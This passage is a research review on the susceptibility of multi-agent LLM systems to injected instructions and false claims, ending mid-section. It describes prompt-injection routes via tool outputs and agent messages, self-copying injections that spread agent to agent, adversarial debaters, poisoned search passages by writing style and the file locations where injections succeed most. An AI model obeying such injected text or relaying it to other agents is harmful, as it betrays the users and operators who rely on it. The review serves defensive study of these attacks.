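# Susceptibility of multi-agent LLM systems to injected content

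## Injected content and how its acceptance is measured

Injected content is any text that an attacker places where an agent will read it. In a multi-agent system built on large language models (LLMs), each agent acts partly on text that other agents wrote, so an attacker who reaches one agent can change what it does or answers and, through its messages, what the others do. Security researchers treat injected content as a form of prompt injection, a weakness of LLM-based software that got its name in 2022. Researchers who study debate between models treat it as a matter of persuasion and conformity. The two groups count different things, so readers can rarely compare their percentages without checking the definitions.

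### Agents and the ways of joining them

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads the history so far, chooses an action such as a web search or another tool call, and adds the result to the history before choosing again. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) formally describes each agent as a model, a set of possible tool calls, a memory, and a function from histories to actions. Everything in the history can therefore affect the next action, whoever wrote it. A multi-agent system consists of several such agents that exchange messages or share a memory.

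In a debate, the agents answer the same question separately, then read one another's answers and answer again, usually for several rounds. In a chain, each agent's output becomes the next agent's input. For example, one agent reads a document, another summarises it and a third edits the summary. In a coordinator-worker system, the coordinator splits a task into parts, assigns them to workers and assembles the results. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that the workers generally cannot see the whole task, so a coordinator's mistake affects everything they do. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) traces the shared message board, or blackboard, to work published in 1980. In the version that *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) presents, agents have no private memory and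 communicate only through a space that all of them can read and write.

These arrangements determine how many agents a single message can reach. A debater's message reaches every other debater in the next round, a message in a chain may reach only the next agent, and a post on a board can be read by all agents.

### One stream of text

In every arrangement, a message ends up inside the receiving agent's prompt. The model processes the developer's instructions, the user's request, tool results and other agents' messages as one sequence of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Developers divide the sequence with role tags, which label a passage as coming from the system, the user or a tool. The tags are supposed to indicate authority, so that the agent treats text from a tool as information rather than as instructions.

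In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why this boundary is weak by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data. Programmers can fully prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, because a database engine can process commands and data separately. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can train it to prefer instructions to data, or mark the data more clearly, but the model still has no built-in way to separate the two. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and that designers should limit what a misled model can do.

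Measurements inside models support this point. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activations which role tag enclosed a passage. They put identical passages inside each tag so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied the classifiers to a conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an openly available OpenAI model. For passages in the style of the model's private reasoning, the classifiers assigned an average probability of 85% to "reasoning" under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the entire conversation was wrapped in user tags. In the last case, the probability of "user" was 2%. These figures come from one short conversation, but Ye and colleagues report the same pattern for other roles and models.

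Injected instructions are harder to recognize in a multi-agent system because agents often send each other legitimate commands and requests. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, observe that injected instructions and genuine messages from other agents arrive through the same text channel, and that agents cannot reliably tell them apart.

### Instructions and claims

Injected content comes in two kinds. The first, an injected instruction, is meant to make the agent take an action. In an example from *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to book a tutoring session. The attacker has added text to the booking tool's reply, and the attack succeeds if the agent then enters a record in an unrelated health-tracking tool. The researchers deliberately chose harmless actions. An agent may refuse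 to delete someone's files because deletion looks dangerous, but it may still follow other instructions from a tool.

An injected claim is meant to make an agent believe or repeat something false. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026), one of three debating agents is assigned to mislead the other two on mathematics and science questions. For each question, the researchers slightly altered the correct answer to produce a plausible wrong one, then told the misleading agent to commit to it, give brief reasons and express no doubt.

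The difference between injected instructions and injected claims matters for defence. If an agent could strictly follow a rule to treat outside text as information and never as commands, it would not obey any injected instruction. It could still accept an injected claim, because the rule allows it to take in information. In a debate, an agent should also change its answer when a peer offers a better one. A false claim may have nothing in its form that marks it as an attack, so the receiving agent has to judge whether it is true.

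A single attack can use both an instruction and a false claim. Paul and Nandy open with a case in which a tool's reply contains an instruction to approve requests. A compliance agent follows it and sends an approval to the coordinator. This approval is a false claim, and the coordinator passes it on without checking.

### Two ways in, and an attack that spreads

The attacker may be able to write only outside content that one of the agents reads, such as a web page, an email or a document. Alternatively, the attacker may control one of the agents, called an adversarial agent, whose messages routinely go to the others. Nilayam and colleagues model the second case. Their adversarial agent differs from an honest one only in its initial prompt. It has the same length limit, so it cannot gain an advantage by writing more.

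Paul and Nandy measured both routes in a six-agent system that analyses financial documents. Injections succeeded in 43% of attempts through tool outputs and 31% through messages between agents, where success means that an agent did something outside its permitted scope. The comparison is rough because each figure combines four attack methods, and for each method the researchers reported the highest rate among three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B). All three models are well behind current systems. The 31% rate is still high, given that a filter at the edge of the system never inspects messages between agents.

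*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) introduced the idea that an injection can pass from agent to agent within a single application. Earlier that year, other researchers had built a worm that spread between the email assistants of different users. In *Prompt Infection*, the injected text makes the first agent abandon its task, includes instructions suited to each agent's tools, and has each agent copy the text into its own output for the next one to read. An agent that never touches outside content can therefore receive the attacker's instructions from another agent.

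The researchers tested this self-copying injection on chains of agents running GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 120 user requests that involved emails, PDFs or web pages. They compared it with a simpler injection that only told the first agent to repeat an order. When all agents could read the whole message history, the copying version did about 14% better on GPT-4o and 209% better on GPT-3.5 in attacks involving scams, malware links or altered content. For data theft, which requires several agents to cooperate, the simpler version did better in longer chains, apparently because copying gave each agent one more thing to get wrong. When agents saw only part of the history, the copying version's success fell by about 20%, since a single agent that did not pass the text on broke the chain. Under the same restriction, the simpler version seldom got past two agents.

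In a second experiment, between 10 and 50 GPT-4o agents talked in random pairs in a simulated town. One agent carried the injection at the start. On average, it reached every agent by turn 4.7 in a population of 10 and by turn 6.3 in a population of 20. Each agent kept memories and recalled those it had rated most important, so the injected text was written to get a high rating. When the text was not written this way, the number of infected agents soon dropped to zero. Later work has extended the idea to agent frameworks in production use, including *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), in which the injected text persists in files between sessions.

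### The measures

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is reached, so it depends on what counts as a case. Paul and Nandy count each attempt, while Kurakin and colleagues count each of their 100 scenarios and let the attacker try many texts on each. Their attack resistance rate (ARR) is the share of scenarios in which the attack failed, so ASR is 100% minus ARR. ARR@k is the share of scenarios in which none of the first k adaptive attempts succeeds. An adaptive attempt is one that the attacker revises based on how the agent reacted to earlier attempts.

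The two ways of counting can give very different results. Suppose each attempt succeeds with 2% probability, independently of the others. The ASR counted by attempts is then 2%, but an attacker with 100 attempts per scenario would succeed in 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, of scenarios. Real attempts are not independent, since an adaptive attacker learns from failure and some scenarios are harder than others, but a low success rate per attempt can still mean a high rate per scenario if the attacker can keep trying.

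Studies also differ in what they count as a successful attack. Kurakin and colleagues require the agent to call the right tool with almost exactly the right contents, so an agent that follows the injected instruction but gets a number wrong counts as having resisted.

The natural unit for measuring acceptance of injected claims is a change of answer. Nilayam and colleagues record whether each honest agent keeps its answer from one round to the next and whether the answer it ends with is right. The harmful-revision rate is the share of all changes that end in a wrong answer, including changes from one wrong answer to another. They measure this rate at the first revision, when the peers' opening answers are the only new information.

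The harmful-revision rate covers only changed answers, so it can hide an attack. For example, honest agents in a group without an attacker might change 20 answers, 18 of them for the worse. If an adversarial agent joins and the honest agents then change 60 answers, 54 of them for the worse, the rate is still 90%, although the number of harmful changes has tripled.

The flip rate avoids this by looking at what the group loses over the whole debate. It starts from the questions that every honest agent answered correctly at the outset, and gives the share on which at least one of them is wrong at the end:

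flip rate = (questions all correct at the start − those of them still all correct at the end) ÷ questions all correct at the start

If the honest agents all answer 80 questions correctly at the start and 60 of those correctly at the end, the flip rate is (80 − 60) ÷ 80, or 25%. A question counts as flipped if even one honest agent no longer answers it correctly. Questions that any honest agent got wrong at the start are excluded, so a group could have a flip rate of 25% and still finish with more correct answers than it had at first.

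Agents also abandon correct answers when nobody is attacking them, so both rates need a baseline. Nilayam and colleagues run the same debate with only honest members. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) studies debates with no attacker. For comparison, it has agents reconsider for the same number of rounds without seeing any peer's answer, which separates the effect of the messages from the effect of reconsidering. It also uses a finer measure, the adoption margin, defined as the log-probability a receiving agent gives to a peer's answer minus the log-probability it gives to its own earlier answer.

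### Read, ignored, refused or obeyed

A failed attack does not show that the agent resisted, because the agent may never have read the injected text. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) placed injected instructions in the first, second or a later tool reply in 20 scenarios with GPT-4o-mini. The attack success rate fell from 60% for the first reply to 20% for the second, largely because the agent finished its work before reaching the second reply in 13 of 20 trials. When the agent did read the text, it obeyed in 12 of 18 trials (67%) for the first reply and 4 of 7 (57%) for the second. With so few trials, this gap is not evidence of a difference in resistance.

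Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, made this separation in a larger study of single agents that read outside content. They gave eight agents long tasks in coding, office work and general tool use, and placed one fixed injected text in a total of 36 locations. A script checked whether the text appeared word for word in what the agent had retrieved. Their conditional ASR includes only the cases where it did.

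They then sorted the failed attacks that the agent had read by how it responded. In the tool-use tasks, GPT-4o ignored the injected text in 81.3% of these cases, explicitly refused it in 0.7%, and tried to obey but failed in the remaining 18.0%. The newer GPT-5.4 ignored it in 66.8%, refused in 33.2%, and never tried to obey. Ignoring the text is thus the most common response even for the more robust model, and it is hard to interpret. An agent that carries on with its task may have recognised the attack or may just not have taken up the instruction, and in the second case a different wording or placement might work. In the 18.0% of cases where GPT-4o tried to obey, it had accepted the instruction, and the attack failed only because the agent could not carry it out.

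GPT-5.4 followed the same instruction 2.6 times as often on average when it appeared in a README or TODO file, where programmers leave notes for one another, as when it appeared in a code or data file. Guo and colleagues call this the trust region effect. Most of the gap comes from two of the seven kinds of attack they tried on coding tasks. An instruction to gather information about the system, for instance, succeeded in 86% of cases in the README and 19% in a code file, whereas attempts to have files deleted failed everywhere. Within a given document, injected instructions succeeded most often at the end. In tool use, the conditional ASR was 51.2% at the end and 39.5% at the start, but in coding the difference was negligible (13.0% against 12.6%).

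Agents differ in their preferred places and in their reading habits. Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro opened the README and TODO files in under 5% of its runs, compared with 77–88% for code and data files. When it did read them, it often followed the injected instructions. Its conditional ASR for those files is therefore high, though unreliable because it is based on few reads, and an attacker who planted text there would seldom succeed. In a debate, an agent can't skip its peers' messages, because the protocol puts all of them into its prompt.

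## How an agent adopts another agent's answer

An agent that reads a peer's answer may keep its own or adopt the peer's. Batra and colleagues broke this step into parts and measured each one. Their debates involve three copies of the same model and no attacker, so a false claim enters only when one of the copies makes a mistake. The measurements therefore describe how agents ordinarily adopt answers, a process that an adversarial agent would try to exploit.

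Their 2,400 questions fall into three equal groups: knowledge and reasoning, values and moral judgment, and safety and refusal. Of these, 1,700 have a reference answer. For the rest, such as policy questions and moral dilemmas, the researchers could measure only whether an agent changed its position. After giving their first answers, the agents debated for three rounds. In the control, called reflection, they reconsidered their answers without seeing their peers' responses. The researchers used Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, three small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The experiments need access to a model's internal states, so the researchers did not test larger closed models.

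### When the new answer is fixed

An agent that changes its answer in a debate usually writes some reasoning before stating the new one. Batra and colleagues tested whether this reasoning led to the change. They took responses in which an agent had changed its answer, deleted everything the agent had written after reading its peers, and made the model answer immediately. If this forced answer matched the one the agent had eventually given, they counted the change as fixed at reading.

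On Qwen, 65.4% of answer changes in debate were fixed at reading, compared with 22.3% in reflection. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% on Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% on Gemma. The questions on which agents changed their answers differed between the two conditions, so the researchers also compared only the questions with changes in both. On those questions, the gap averaged 40.9 percentage points on Qwen, 15.6 on Llama and 35.9 on Gemma.

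Some of this gap follows from the set-up. In a debate, the new answer is usually already in the prompt, because a peer has just given it. In reflection, the prompt contains only the answer that the agent is about to abandon, so an agent that is forced to answer has no other answer to copy. The agent's own reasoning may also play a part, since about a third of Qwen's changes in debate and half of Gemma's were not yet fixed when the agent had read the prompt.

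In two further controls, run only on Qwen, the researchers replaced the deleted reasoning with other text. The first inserted a neutral sentence, repeated to match the length of the original reasoning. The rates were then 62.9% in debate and 15.6% in reflection, so the gap does not depend on how many tokens the model processes before it answers. The second inserted reasoning that the model had written for a different question. The gap shrank to 4.6 points, which Batra and colleagues take as evidence that arbitrary reasoning does not preserve the effect. However, the rate in debate fell only to 52.6%, while the rate in reflection more than doubled, to 48.0%, so the gap shrank mainly because the reflection rate rose. Irrelevant text may make an agent more likely to abandon its previous answer, but the experiment did not test this. More than half of the changes in debate still matched the forced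 answer, so the result does not show that unrelated reasoning cancels a peer's influence.

### The adoption margin

A forced answer shows only which option the model prefers. The adoption margin also shows by how much. With X for the agent's previous answer and Y for the disagreeing peer's, it is

m = log p(Y) − log p(X)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each answer at the point where it must choose. The logarithm is natural and the unit is the logit. Since m is the logarithm of the odds p(Y)/p(X), a shift of d logits multiplies those odds by eᵈ. A shift of 0.59 multiplies them by about 1.8, and a shift of 1.31 by about 3.7.

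For example, suppose an agent gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the peer's 10% before it reads the peer's message. The odds of the peer's answer are 1 to 8. A shift of 0.59 brings them to about 1 to 4.4, and a shift of 1.31 to about 1 to 2.2. Both shifts together bring them to 1 to 1.2, so the agent still slightly prefers its own answer. A message can therefore shift the margin a lot without changing any answer, and a much weaker message can change the answer of an agent that was almost undecided.

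### The peer's answer and its reasoning

The two shifts in this example are Batra and colleagues' measurements on Qwen. They edited the peer messages in cases where at least one peer disagreed. Messages with only the final answer shifted the margin by 0.59 logits compared with no message, and messages with the reasoning but not the final-answer line shifted it by 1.31. The reasoning thus accounts for 1.31 ÷ (0.59 + 1.31), or 69%, of the total. Its share was similar for questions on knowledge (66%), values (70%) and safety (72%).

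The reasoning's share was 60% on Gemma across all questions. The researchers report Llama's share only for values questions, where it was 65.8% on Llama and 68.4% on Gemma. Gemma is also much easier to sway than Qwen. The complete messages shifted Gemma's margin by 5.23 logits and Qwen's by 1.95.

On Qwen, the effects of the answer alone and the reasoning alone add up almost exactly to the effect of the complete message. On Llama, their sum is 0.69 logits smaller than the effect of the complete message, so the answer and reasoning have more effect together than their separate effects combined. On Gemma, the sum is 0.43 logits larger, as would happen if the two partly duplicated each other. Some duplication is likely in any case, because an argument often still makes clear which option it favours after its last line is removed. The effect attributed to the reasoning therefore includes some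 of the answer's influence.

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) reports a similar pattern in debates among five agents, using MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. It identifies 487 agent-question pairs in which the agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone and when it saw only a peer's answer, but adopted the peer's answer when it could read the reasoning. The section on apparent evidence discusses whether the reasoning has to be good.

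Batra and colleagues also traced how the messages reach the answer inside the model. Language models draw on earlier text mainly through attention, which lets each position in the sequence take in information from earlier positions. Blocking attention to the peer messages from all later positions removed the messages' whole effect on Llama and Gemma, but only 80% of it on Qwen. In 24 of Qwen's 32 layers, information travels forward in a running summary, which blocking attention does not affect. A monitor that tracked only attention would miss part of a peer's influence in models built this way.

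### Who is said to have written it

The same text can affect an agent differently when it is attributed to a different author. In each prompt used by Batra and colleagues, one passage is labeled as the agent's own previous opinion and the others as its peers' opinions. They swapped the text of the agent's passage with that of a disagreeing peer, without changing the wording. They also moved the agent's own passage from after the peers' passages to before them, to check whether position mattered.

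In another experiment, they gave the agent one peer response with a short description of its source in parentheses. The source was either a tenured professor in the field or an ordinary member of the public, and its track record on similar questions was strong, poor or unknown. The table gives the shifts in logits and, in brackets, the factor by which each shift multiplies the odds.

| Change in the prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
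|---|---|---|---|
| Same text marked as the agent's own instead of a peer's | +0.749 (×2.1) | +1.086 (×3.0) | +1.302 (×3.7) |
| Same text in a different position | −0.019 (×0.98) | +0.024 (×1.02) | −0.032 (×0.97) |
| Strong instead of poor track record (ordinary person) | +0.560 (×1.8) | +0.876 (×2.4) | +1.905 (×6.7) |
| Professor instead of ordinary person (unknown track record) | +0.077 (×1.1) | +0.011 (×1.0) | +0.793 (×2.2) |
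| Professor with a poor track record instead of no description | −0.203 (×0.8) | −0.985 (×0.4) | −0.966 (×0.4) |

The odds that an agent adopts an answer are two to four times higher when the prompt presents the answer as the agent's own, while the answer's position makes almost no difference. An attacker who could edit an agent's record of its earlier output might therefore influence it more than one who could only send it messages, although Batra and colleagues did not test such an attack.

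Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, found the opposite tendency. They measured how much identity labels lead agents to favour a peer's answer or their own, and found that agents defer unduly to peers far more often than they hold unduly to their own answers. They remedy this by removing the labels, so that an agent cannot tell its own previous response from a peer's. The two studies use different measures and models. Both show that the labels matter, but the direction of the bias may need to be checked for each model.

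Track record had a larger effect than status on all three models. Some difference is expected, because the descriptions of poor and strong track records are further apart in meaning than those of the two levels of status. To adjust for this, Batra and colleagues scaled the changes that track record and status produce in the models' internal state to the same size. Track record still had 3.7 times the effect of status on Qwen and 14.3 times on Llama, but only 1.4 times on Gemma. A professor's title did not make up for a poor record, and on Llama and Gemma a professor with a poor record was slightly less persuasive than an ordinary person with one.

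In these experiments, a track record is only an unsupported phrase in the prompt. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) examined whether models can judge a peer's reliability from a history of past interactions. The models made little use of the history and relied on superficial cues in the current exchange. If this holds generally, an agent could trust a peer that the prompt describes as reliable and overlook evidence that it is not. That would help an attacker who can influence how the system describes its agents.

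A credential relevant to the task may also work more like a track record than a title does. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models went along with an incorrect majority in 13.3% of cases when the peers had no stated identity, and in 23.5% when the majority had a safety credential. A majority without the credential lowered the rate by about 10 points. The rate rose to 35.8% when a single peer without the credential gave the correct answer against a majority that had it, but was 20.6% when the correct peer also had the credential.

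### Experts, superiors and other agents

Studies with other tasks disagree about how much authority matters. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, found a large effect of expertise. They gave four models yes/no questions, together with a sentence stating that one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other LLMs had all given the same answer. The sentence contained no reasons, and the answer in it was correct only half the time. When it was wrong and came from nine sources, the models gave the same wrong answer as follows:

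| Question set | Nine experts | Nine other LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning) | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| ETHICS (moral judgment) | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Friends had about the same influence as other LLMs. These percentages include errors the models would have made anyway, because on a yes/no question any wrong answer agrees with the wrong sources. On BoolQ, the models answered 10–12% of the questions incorrectly without any outside opinion, so nine LLMs raised the error rate by only a few points, while nine experts more than tripled it.

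Bajaj and Tiganj also measured the answer probabilities of one model, Llama 3.3 70B, on BoolQ. Nine wrong experts shifted its log-odds towards their answer by 7.97, while nine wrong LLMs shifted them by 3.70, which multiplies the odds by about 40. Such a large shift added few errors, which suggests that the models were very sure of most of their answers at the start.

In a second experiment, the models learned that one human and one LLM disagreed. They seldom changed the answer they had given alone. When they did, they moved towards a human expert rather than the LLM in 81–95% of cases, depending on the question set, but towards a friend rather than the LLM in only 28–40%.

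This seems to conflict with the weak effect of a professor's title on Qwen and Llama. An important difference is that Batra and colleagues' agents read an argument along with the answer, while Bajaj and Tiganj's models had only the label to judge it by. "Expert" may also suggest skill at this kind of question, which is closer to a track record than to status. The studies also used different models, and no experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time.

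*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) reports that authority had little effect on whether agents conformed. In 100 scenarios, groups of 20 agents discussed a rule, such as a return to the office. YS gave 16 agents in each group a private belief that the rule was bad and told them to fit in. The authority behind the rule had five levels, from a few people mentioning it casually to an order from the top. Averaged over eight models, between 80% and 88% of the dissenting agents conformed in public, depending on the level. The rate showed no steady trend as authority increased, and it was highest at the weakest level.

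The levels differ significantly in a test on all the data (p = 0.005), although six of the eight models show no significant difference individually. Each level also has its own scenarios, so differences in topic could hide or imitate an effect of authority. The rates were also so high that authority had little room to raise them. More importantly, YS measured what agents said after they had received a belief to conceal, so it doesn't show whether an agent would accept a false claim from an authority as true. YS classified the statements by keyword count and counted neutral ones as conforming.

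The remaining study, *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025), concerns injected instructions. It tested whether 18 models would run a harmful program. Seventeen did so when the request came in the user's prompt, 15 when it was hidden in a document the agent retrieved, and all 18 when another agent passed it on. The researchers conclude that models trust other agents more than they trust people or documents.

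However, the experiment does not isolate trust, because the agent's role also differed between conditions. The agent that received the request from a peer had only one job, to carry out that peer's commands, whereas the agent in the document condition was answering a user's question. This difference alone could explain the result. Lupinacci and colleagues also counted a model as vulnerable if any of up to 18 attempts succeeded, so the totals do not show how readily each model complied. All of the models date from mid-2025 or earlier. The study does show that an agent whose job is to execute commands may provide no check on the agent that sends them, and many coordinator-worker systems contain such agents.

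### Influence without a named speaker

In all the experiments on answers described so far, the wrong answer comes from someone, so they don't show whether a model responds to the source or just to an answer in its prompt. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) separated the two by removing the source. A model first answered a multiple-choice question. The researchers then inserted six lines that all asserted the wrong option the model had rated most likely, and asked again.

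They ran the test on seven datasets with six open-weight models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Their main measure, the harmful revision rate, is the share of initially correct answers that became wrong. Nilayam and colleagues use the same name for a different measure, which covers only answers that changed.

| Text before the second answer | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
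| Six lines asserting an option that does not exist | 15.2% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Six assertions by numbered people | 57.4% |
| Six assertions with no speaker | 66.5% |
| Six assertions by named people in a conversational style | 66.8% |
| Six assertions by a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Compared with a request to double-check, the expert panel raised the rate by 69 points, and the assertions with no speaker raised it by 56 points, about four-fifths as much. Attributing the assertions to numbered people lowered the rate on average but raised it on two of the six models. Most of the panel's advantage came from its introductory sentence. On questions where the model had not been nearly certain, tagging each line "Expert" added 1.9 points, and the introduction added another 8.8.

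The number of speakers mattered less than one might expect. In a separate test with two models and two datasets, a single named speaker changed 51.3% of correct answers, and six different speakers, with one line each, changed 62.7%. A single unattributed assertion changed 91.6%, and an assertion repeated over six lines changed 74.7%. An attacker who can insert a claim into the prompt without a name may therefore not need to make several speakers appear to agree.

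Asserting an option that does not exist had almost no effect, so the models were not responding to just any text. They also took some account of what the text was supposed to be. In another test with the same two models, calling the assertions an unrelated random string reduced the rate from 97.0% for the bare assertions to 52.0%. When the models were asked to explain answers they had changed without any speaker present, they gave reasons about the question itself in 95% of cases and almost never mentioned reconsidering. As in the debates, the written reasons are a poor guide to what caused the change.

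Hu and Qu's figures probably overstate the influence of such text on an agent doing ordinary work. The models had to choose an option at once, without writing any reasoning. When the researchers hid the options and let two of the models answer freely, the models still changed 75.4% of their correct answers to wrong ones after seeing the assertions without a speaker, but they changed about 49% when only asked to double-check. The assertions added 26.5 points, less than half of the 56 points in the main test, and the expert panel added only another 2.1.

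Batra and colleagues' reflection control removes both the peers and their answers, so the difference between debate and reflection cannot show how much depends on the presence of a peer. To test that, an experimenter would need a third condition in which the prompt includes the same answers without attributing them to an agent.

### The effect on the group

When agents adopt one another's answers, they agree more often, including on wrong answers. Batra and colleagues compared the majority answer after three rounds of debate with a vote on the agents' first answers. Debate raised accuracy by 1.2 points on both Qwen (from 88.0% to 89.2%) and Gemma. The 0.5-point gain on Llama was within the margin of error. These results cover only questions on which every response contained a readable answer. Without this restriction, debate appears to gain about three points, because unreadable answers are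 most common in the first round and lower the vote's accuracy.

All three agents agreed on a wrong answer more often after debate than after reflection. The rate rose from 6.6% of questions with reflection to 9.8% with debate on Qwen, from 11.8% to 19.2% on Llama, and by 3.6 points on Gemma. When the initial majority was wrong, all three agents ended up agreeing on that wrong answer in 76% of cases after debate on both Qwen and Llama, compared with 54% on Qwen and 43% on Llama after reflection.

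Debate mostly reinforced the answer that most agents started with. Among groups that began with a two-to-one split and became unanimous, 73–83% settled on the initial majority's answer, depending on the model. This would help an adversarial agent whenever the two honest agents initially disagree, because it could side with the one that is wrong and create a two-to-one majority for that answer.

A majority vote corrects mistakes only if the voters do not all make the same ones. Batra and colleagues expressed this as the number of effective independent voters in a group of three:

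n = 3 ÷ (1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the agents' results, with each agent scored as right or wrong. The group is equivalent to three independent voters if the agents' errors are independent (ρ = 0), about 1.07 if ρ is 0.9, and one if the agents are always right or wrong together (ρ = 1).

The researchers extended the debates to twelve rounds on 600 of the questions. Where the agents had initially disagreed, a group's answers after debate were equivalent to those of 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after reflection, in which each agent worked alone. By the end, 94–99% of the debating groups were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the reflection groups. On the initially disputed questions that had a reference answer, 40–57% of the debating groups agreed on a wrong answer, compared with 9–21% of the reflection groups. These last percentages are imprecise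 because they are based on only about 45 groups.

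## Tone and style of the message

An attacker can phrase the same claim as a news item, a lecture or a piece of gossip. It is hard to measure whether this choice matters, because changing the tone usually changes other features of the message. A lecture tends to be longer than gossip, cite more sources and suggest a more expert author. An experiment on tone therefore has to hold the claim, length, evidence and apparent source constant.

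Batra and colleagues found that a peer's reasoning and the description of its author both shift an agent's answer, so a difference in either could be mistaken for an effect of tone. Source is especially hard to separate from tone. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026), models generally yielded more to an assertive user than to a neutral one, and more still to an expert in the field. The experiment thus puts assertiveness, which is part of tone, on the same scale as expertise, which is part of source. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, gave models high- or low-status roles, such as principal and teacher. They found, with some variation, that status affected both the speakers' language and their success at persuasion.

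The way a prompt describes a source may change whether the source's authority affects the model's answer. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models agreed with a user's opinion regardless of the expertise the user claimed. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) attributes this kind of null result to prompts in which users describe their own skill. It argues that authority matters when the prompt credits the answer to a third person with a recognised position, such as a board-certified physician.

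### Tone and false claims

Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, found large differences between styles. They tested single agents that read poisoned search results, not agents that read one another's messages. Each agent used a search tool to judge whether claims were true. The researchers took 150 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of fact-checked claims, and inserted passages into the tool's replies that were meant to produce the wrong verdict. A Gemini model wrote each passage in three styles: a neutral news style that stated plain facts, a formal professorial style that added citations and statistics, and an informal, hedged rumour style. No Gemini models were among the agents tested.

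The table gives the share of verdicts that were wrong, excluding cases where the agent declined to give one. Zhan and colleagues call this the drift rate.

| Agent | No poisoned passages | News | Professor | Rumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 58.7% | 46.7% | 38.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.0% | 40.7% | 26.7% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.4% | 51.3% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.8% | 71.4% | 66.3% | 56.9% |
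| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.7% | 53.7% | 44.0% | 36.7% |
| All agents | 7.9% | 54.8% | 42.4% | 36.9% |

The news style misled every agent most often. The 18-point gap between news and rumour is about as large as the effect of adding more poisoned text in a separate test. In that test, the drift rate rose from 40.2% when one of ten retrieved passages was false to 55.8% with three, but only to 57.9% with five.

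Zhan and colleagues had expected the professorial style to work best. They suggest that training makes agents distrust openly persuasive text but accept neutral statements uncritically. The experiment can't confirm this because it held only the claim constant across the three styles. The professorial passages added apparent evidence in the form of citations and statistics, the rumours used hedges that lowered their stated confidence, and the researchers don't report matching the passages for length. The professorial passages were less effective than the news passages despite the added evidence, so either the evidence didn't help or something else about the style outweighed it. The drift rate also excludes abstentions, so it wouldn't show whether one style made agents decline to answer more often.

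The five agents are also old. Zhan and colleagues repeated part of the study on five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With half of the passages poisoned, the average drift rate was 42.5%, compared with 58.4% for the original group. They did not repeat the comparison of styles, so the styles may rank differently for newer models.

A smaller experiment in the same study, with much tighter control of the text, used pairs of passages that made the same claim, differed only in markers of certainty such as "results suggest" and "results prove", and were within 5% of each other in length. Agents wrongly rejected 14.5% of true claims when the wording was hedged and 6.8% when it was confident. For false claims, the error rates were similar (43.1% hedged, 45.7% confident). An attacker might therefore get agents to reject a true statement by rewording it more cautiously.

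This ratio appears to be based on very few errors. The published percentages fit about 15 true claims per agent, which would mean 10 errors on 69 hedged claims and 5 on 73 confident ones. The higher error rate on hedged claims comes entirely from Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which each got 26.7% of hedged claims wrong and 6.7% of confident ones. GPT-4o and Claude showed no difference, and Qwen made slightly more errors on confident claims.

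Zhan and colleagues also tested whether signs of credibility have the same effect in a different attack, in which an agent searched for academic papers and the attacker added fake ones that cited each other in a circle. Agents entered 55.4% of these traps when the fakes looked convincing and named prestigious venues, and 26.4% when they contained obvious anomalies. However, a statistical model trained to predict which false passages would mislead an agent did little better than chance at predicting which traps it would enter, and a model trained on the traps did no better at predicting which passages would mislead it. An agent that resists false claims in every style may therefore still waste effort following false references.

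*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) studied emotional tone in single-turn debates. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. One agent explained the correct answer neutrally, while another defended a false answer in forceful, emotional language without admitting any doubt. A judge read both answers in random order, chose one and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The same model played all three roles, and the study tested five open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

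Their basic measure, the persuasion override rate, is the share of questions on which the judge chooses the false answer. They also introduced a version that gives more weight to errors the judge is sure about:

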